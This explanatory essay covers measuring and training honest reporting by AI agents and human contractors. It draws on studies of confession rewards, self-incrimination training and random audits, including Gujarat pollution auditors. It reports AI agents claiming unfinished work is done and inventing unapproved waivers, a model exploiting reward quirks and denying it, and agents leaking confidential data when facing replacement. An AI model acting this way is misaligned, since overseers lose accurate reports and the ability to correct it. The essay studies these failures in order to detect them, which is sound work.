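When training rewards only success, how often a model admits failure depends largely on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to admit when it failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it to solve the puzzles, with no reward for admissions, and repeated this 20 times. The share of puzzles solved was fairly stable, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

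Tiny differences were enough to cause this. In the most extreme case, ten runs continued from the same half-trained model and differed only in the random sampling of later answers, yet their final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. Neutral phrases varied in the same way. A polite opening that no rule governed ended up anywhere from absent to very common, but when a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end.

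One reason training can make a model admit failure less often is that the reward applies to the whole answer. When the model fails and admits it, the answer gets a low score, and training makes all of it less probable, including the admission. In a small pilot, protecting the admission from this penalty raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. But it did not make repeated runs reliably more alike, so the whole-answer reward is only part of the explanation.

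Directly rewarding the model for admitting failure worked in Feng and colleagues' code experiments, but only while the model still sometimes did so. Once admissions had disappeared from its answers, there was nothing to reward. A developer should therefore teach the model to admit failure before the main training, and start rewarding it before the habit fades. Another option is to penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed answers. This penalty roughly halved the variation between runs, and in a larger model it cut false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%. However, it made the small model somewhat worse at solving the puzzles.

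The simplest direct reward gives 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c between 0 and 1 for admitting defeat. A model that maximises this reward should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above c. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training often doesn't produce this behaviour. In a maze with an easy safe exit worth 0.4, a small network soon learned to take the exit every time. When the exit was worth 0.1, the network almost never took it, and only a narrow range of values in between gave useful results.

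The collapse follows from the push formula. Early in training, attempts fail so often that giving up earns more reward on average than trying. The network then gives up more and more often until it stops making attempts, so it can no longer be rewarded for succeeding.

Arora and colleagues solve this by giving extra weight to rare outcomes. Suppose 1 answer in 16 succeeds, the model gives up in the other 15, and c is 0.4. Under the ordinary reward, the success counts 2.5 times as much as each of the others. Under their rule, it counts 25 times as much, which is enough to keep the model attempting answers.

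They applied the method to AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model trained only to succeed gave wrong answers on 79.1% of attempts. Their most cautious model did so on 8.9%, and its rate of correct answers was 3.1 percentage points lower, so it must have declined to answer more than 70% of the time. The grader knew the right answer to every training problem, so these results apply to admissions that the developer can check in full.

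### A separate reward for confessions

In these schemes, admitting a fault can reduce the agent's reward for the task. Suppose an agent's faulty repair passes the quick check and earns a reward of 1, while admitting the fault would earn 0.4. Training will then favour leaving the fault unreported.

Joglekar and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained a model to answer as usual and then write a *confession*, an account of whether it misbehaved. They rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how the answer scored. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report in *Split Personality Training* that the trained models seldom left misbehaviour out of their confessions.

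In the example, the faulty repair earns 1 whatever the agent confesses. If an accurate confession adds 1 and an inaccurate one adds nothing, the agent earns 2 by admitting the fault and 1 by hiding it. This works only if the developer never uses a confession to reduce the reward for the task. The agent therefore has as much reason to cheat as before, and the confession only makes the cheating visible.

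The honesty reward also needs a grader that can tell whether a confession is accurate. An admission shows the grader where to look, but to confirm that there is nothing to confess, the grader has to examine the whole answer. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of true admissions and gives the full reward of 1 to every denial it doesn't examine. An honest admission then earns 0.9 on average. If the grader examines a random share p of denials and gives nothing to the false ones, a false denial earns 1 − p on average. The grader therefore has to examine more than 10% of denials for an honest admission to earn more than a false denial. If it always recognised a true admission, any share above zero would be enough.

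Where a grader can't verify confessions at all, a developer could fall back on peer prediction between models, with the weaknesses described earlier.

### Training a model to report its own misbehaviour

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, use examples instead of rewards. They give an agent a tool called report_scheming() and train it to call the tool whenever it secretly does something that its user has not asked for. They call this *self-incrimination*. The training has three steps:

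1. In 45 artificial settings, an agent does a task for a user while following an instruction to pursue a hidden side task.
2. A labeller who knows about the side task marks every action that contributes to it, and the researchers insert a call to the reporting tool beside each one.
3. The model trains on about 400 pairs of these edited records.

They then tested the models in 15 new settings, where the tasks were about twice as long. The main measure is the share of cases in which the agent completes the side task without detection:

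| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The trained GPT-4.1 still carried out the side tasks when instructed to. Assuming it succeeded about as often as before training, it reported roughly nine in ten of its successes. It hardly ever called the tool when it had done nothing wrong. The method also caught more than a separate GPT-4.1 monitoring the agent's actions did.

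The researchers compared this with training the model to ignore hidden side tasks. That also reduced undetected misbehaviour, but the model began to ignore harmless instructions, following only 4% of them, down from 97%. Self-incrimination did not cause this problem, probably because it adds one small action and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

The labeller could verify every example because the researchers had planted the misbehaviour. Cases in which nobody told the agent to misbehave are more important. Lee and colleagues tested some in which an agent with a general goal managed a company's emails and discovered that an executive planned to replace it. The agent sometimes leaked confidential information or did something worse. The self-reporting carried over to these cases and improved as the number of training pairs rose from 42 to 395.

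The method does not aim to make a model honest in general. A model that wrongly believes a repair is finished isn't hiding anything, so it has no reason to call the tool. The habit of calling the tool might also fade if the developer later trains the model only on task success, as admissions did in some of Feng and colleagues' runs. A developer should therefore do this training last or repeat the test after any later training.

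### Carrying honesty over to cases nobody could check

Dietz and colleagues ran a stricter test by training a model to report on its own conduct without training it on the kind of misconduct they later tested. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a preference for irrelevant population figures, and to deny doing so. When asked to review its own answers, this model never admitted exploiting the quirks.

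The reviewer is a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on after the model has answered. Training these weights can't change the model's normal answers because they are off while it works. The training examples covered subjects such as fabricated statistics and unsafe requests. To label them, a stronger model compared answers written with and without a prompt that encouraged misbehaviour, so it had more information than an ordinary reader of the answer would. One version of the training left out everything related to reward exploitation.

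That version still identified 96.3% of the answers that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.6% of those that did not. An ordinary Llama model that had not learned the quirks identified only 46.1% when reviewing the same answers. The reviewer often named the actual quirk in its explanations, which suggests that it drew on information inside the model and not just on how the answers looked.

The figures are probably somewhat too favourable. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once, tried two to four wordings of the review request, and reported the best. Half of the test answers were exploits, far more than a company would normally expect. If only 1% were exploits, more than four in five of the reviewer's accusations would be false at the same error rates. A company using such a reviewer would have to confirm each accusation before penalising anyone, and could not assume that every answer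 the reviewer cleared was honest.

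## Measuring whether reports have become truthful

When one proven lie costs the contractor its pay for the whole batch, checking 2 of 1,000 reports at random is enough to make lying unprofitable. But if both reports are true, the company has learned very little about the other 998. Even if three quarters of the reports were false, both of the checked reports would be true about 6% of the time.

In general, if a share x of reports is false, m random checks find none of them with a probability of about (1 − x)^m. A company that wants to be 95% confident can rule out any x that makes this probability less than 5%. The largest share it can't rule out is therefore

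x = 1 − 0.05^(1/m),

which is close to 3/m once m is more than about 20. (The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20.)

| Random checks, all clean | Largest share of false reports the company can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One false report in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/m, and two raise it to about 6.3/m. If one of 300 checked reports is false, the share of all reports that are false could therefore be as high as 1.6%.

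These figures assume that checks catch every false report. If an engineer spots only 80% of false reports, the bound after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to 1.25%. The engineer may miss far more than the company thinks. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an AI-written version of the text viewer `less` in which eleven unused command-line options remained after four rounds of audits. The program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests.

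False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If 1% of checks on true reports wrongly find a fault, 300 checks on a perfectly honest contractor will produce about three apparent lies. A company that knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share of checks that fail − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If 9 of the 300 checks fail, and the engineer spots 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful reports, the best estimate of the share of lies is 2.5%, lower than the 3% of checks that failed.

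### A separate sample for measurement

The company could pool its deterrent checks over time. Twenty random checks on each of 15 batches give 300 checks, and if all are clean, the average share of false reports over those batches is probably below 1%. But this takes 15,000 repairs, and a recent change may not show in the average. If the contractor starts lying in one report in ten, the 20 checks on the next batch have a 12% chance of finding no false reports.

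Checking 300 randomly chosen reports from a single batch is quicker. The contractor shouldn't know in advance which batch this will be, because the company would then learn how honest the contractor is when 30% of its reports are checked, which is little evidence of how honest it is when 2% are checked. The contract could let the company examine any report for its statistics but allow penalties only for the 20 reports chosen by the public draw. The extra checks then don't change the contractor's incentives, and the engineer has less reason to overlook a doubtful case.

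To find out whether a scheme has made reports more truthful, the company also needs to check a sample of reports from before the scheme began. Smaller improvements take more checks to detect. With 900 checks before and 900 after, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false reports from 5% to 2.5%. For a fall from 40% to 10%, it needs only about 30 checks before and 30 after to have the same chance.

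Targeted checks can't be used to estimate the share of false reports without reweighting. Suppose, as before, that the contractor marks 100 of its reports as doubtful and 30% of those are false, compared with 3% of the other 900. Then 5.7% of all its reports are false. If the company checks 50 doubtful reports and 30 of the others, it will typically find 15 false reports in the first group and 1 in the second. That is 20% of the 80 checked reports, more than three times the true share.

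To correct this, the company weights each false report it finds by the number of reports it represents. Each false report in the doubtful group counts as 2, because the company checked half of that group, and each one in the other group counts as 30. The estimate is 15 × 2 + 1 × 30, or 60 false reports in 1,000.

That estimate is close to the truth, but it depends heavily on luck. The 30 checks on ordinary reports find no false reports 40% of the time, and the estimate then drops to 3%. If they find two, it rises to 9%. The company therefore needs plenty of checks in this large group, even though most of them will find nothing false. If it never checks ordinary reports, it can't estimate how many of them are false, however it weights its other checks.

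### Re-checking pollution auditors in Gujarat

Even with good samples, a comparison over time can mislead, because the later repairs may have been easier. An experiment with a randomly chosen control group avoids this problem.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The agents are outside auditors, whose reports factories with high pollution potential must submit each year. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the required samples, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them all.

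The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers took the same measurements again for a random 20% of readings, on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

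Late in the second year, the engineers also visited some of the control factories. Nobody had told the auditors that this might happen. The results did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay, so these visits were purely a measurement sample.

At the control factories, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported that about 84% were. Auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

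The treated factories also polluted less than the control factories, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which face the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate is sensitive to a few very high readings at control factories, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

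Auditors at the treated factories had become more honest, so they reported more pollution than auditors at the control factories did. A regulator without independent measurements might have wrongly concluded that the reforms had made pollution worse.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from re-checking, because every treated factory received every part of the treatment. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts probably work only in combination with others. For example, if factories had still chosen their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business, even with re-checking.

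The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the treated factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, which suggests that money mattered. Audit firms also became more accurate at control factories when engineers had recently re-checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that the risk of a re-check has its own effect. A company that copies only the 20% re-check rate has no good reason to expect the 80% fall.

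### Audit letters in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested the threat of a check more directly in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). They took a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers and had the tax authority thoroughly audit a random half of them. The next year, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves. It told some that they would certainly be audited, and others that half of the recipients would be.

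The first year's audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the audits and the letters then raised self-reported income, but neither affected income that third parties reported.

A taxpayer who leaves out a salary that the employer has already reported is almost certain to be caught, so there was little evasion for the letters to deter. Reporting such income accurately is little evidence that a taxpayer is honest about other income. The same applies to a contractor whose software records which files changed. Suppose 80% of the contractor's claims can be checked against these records and are all true, while 5% of the rest are false. Only 1% of all the claims are then false, so the company should measure the accuracy of the other 20% separately.

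The reports themselves are also limited as evidence. The group that received letters reported higher income, which shows that the threat reduced evasion, but not how much evasion remained. Measuring the remaining evasion takes another round of audits.

### How often AI agents report unfinished work as done

Published rates of false reports by AI agents range from almost none to more than half, partly because researchers count different things.

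The 37% that Yang and colleagues found is a share of all work reports. They drew 500 random sessions, picked one report from each where they could, and kept 435 reports. One author compared each report with the record of the agent's earlier work, and another verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the record contradicted it or the claim went beyond what the record supported. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

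Counting complaints would miss many false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed problems that developers raised in 20,574 sessions. In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a job item by item, and the agent answered that all ten tasks were in place. The feature then failed because the database lacked a column. The developer discovered that the report was false only because they tried the feature straight away.

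*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on longer jobs, using checks that the agents mostly couldn't see. Each of its 69 tasks consists of 5 to 15 large requests, and the agent has to build on its own earlier code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every request in a task in only 18.5% of attempts. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success.

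A step counts as failed if it misses even one requirement, so many of these reports may be honest mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found that agents often checked their work only against their own expectations. Such checks are poor evidence that the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents' code passed 52.9% of the hidden tests when the agents' own final tests had passed, and 47.9% when they had failed. A company therefore shouldn't use an agent's own tests as the ground truth. A penalty can't make an agent admit a fault it hasn't noticed, though it may give the agent a reason to look harder.

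*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small jobs with a tempting shortcut and a hidden check. In 12 runs each, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. But 12 runs without this behavior can't rule out a true rate as high as 22% for any one configuration.

The counting method can also change the results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used automatic rules to find cases where an agent's last test run passed and it then claimed success. The share of such cases was 61.3% under the original rules and 56.3% under an independent version of the same rules. A company that changed its counting software between two measurements could mistake a difference like this for a change in honesty.

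Human judgments also need a second check. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a second reading overturned 2 of 15 provisional findings of overclaiming by an agent. The author had confirmed one of those two on the first pass, even though the agent had begun its message by saying that the functions were not implemented and had asked the user for a decision.

Above all, the rate of false reports depends on which reports the denominator includes. In the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, or about 55% of all runs. The share of all reports that are false can fall just because the agent does better work. Suppose the contractor leaves 100 of 1,000 repairs unfinished and hides half of them, so 5% of its reports are false. With better tools, it leaves only 20 unfinished but hides them all. The share of all reports that are false drops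 to 2%, even though the share of unfinished repairs it hides has risen from 50% to 100%.

To measure honesty separately from skill, the company should estimate the share of faults that the contractor admits. It can count the "not done" reports without checking them, since the contractor has no reason to make a false one. It can then estimate the number of hidden faults from random checks of "done" reports. If the contractor admits 50 faults and the company estimates that another 50 are hidden, the contractor is admitting about half.

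With an AI agent, it may be easier to plant faults. The company could mix 60 repairs it knows are impossible into the agent's work. If the agent admits failure on all 60, the company can be 95% confident that the agent hides less than 5% of failures of that kind. Random checks would take far longer to show this, because most of them land on repairs that the agent finished. The planted repairs have to look like ordinary ones, or the agent may treat them differently.

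### Warning signs

Some patterns in the reports suggest that an agent is avoiding detection instead of telling the truth. None of them proves it, but the company can use each one to decide where to make some extra random checks.

An unusual number of reports just on the safe side of a threshold may be a sign of false reporting. At the control factories in Gujarat, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Without the engineers' readings, the bunching could have been explained innocently, because a factory might spend just enough on pollution control to comply. There was less bunching under the reforms, but 39% of auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

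If a company checks every invoice above $100, it should look for a cluster just below $100 and compare a random sample of those invoices with the work billed. A cluster can also be harmless, as it is for the teacher in the home exam, where all claims at or below the cutoff earn the same grade.

Another bad sign is that admissions fall while faults don't. Suppose the contractor admits 20 unfinished repairs in a new batch, down from 50. If checks of 300 "done" reports suggest that about 80 others are unfinished, the total is still about 100 and the contractor has only become less open. Targeted checks can cause this by making it safer to stay silent about a fault than to admit it. Likewise, fewer confessions from a model trained to confess are good news only if independent checks also find fewer faults.

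False reports may also move into a category that nobody checks. The agents in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* often skipped a feature and claimed that it had been waived, although the plan contained no waiver and the human operator had not approved one. A company that checks only "done" reports would miss these claims, so its random sample should include some "waived" and "not needed" reports, especially if those reports become more common after checks begin.

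The most serious sign of trouble is that the agent reports honestly only where it expects checks. In Gujarat, some audit firms worked at the same time at treated factories, where re-checks were routine, and at control factories. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treated factory than at a control factory. A regulator who had measured accuracy only at treated factories would have thought these firms much more honest than they were.

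It is hard to measure honesty more than once where agents don't expect checks, because they learn from the first check to expect others. The firms that reported more accurately on control factories after a re-check had probably realised that engineers might visit those factories too. The first unannounced sample is therefore likely to be the best evidence of how agents report without checks.

For a coding agent, the company can have an engineer check a random sample of reports on repairs that come with a visible test suite and another sample on similar repairs that don't, then compare how often the reports are false. If 1% of reports are false in the first group and 10% in the second, checking about 100 reports in each group would detect the difference roughly four times out of five.
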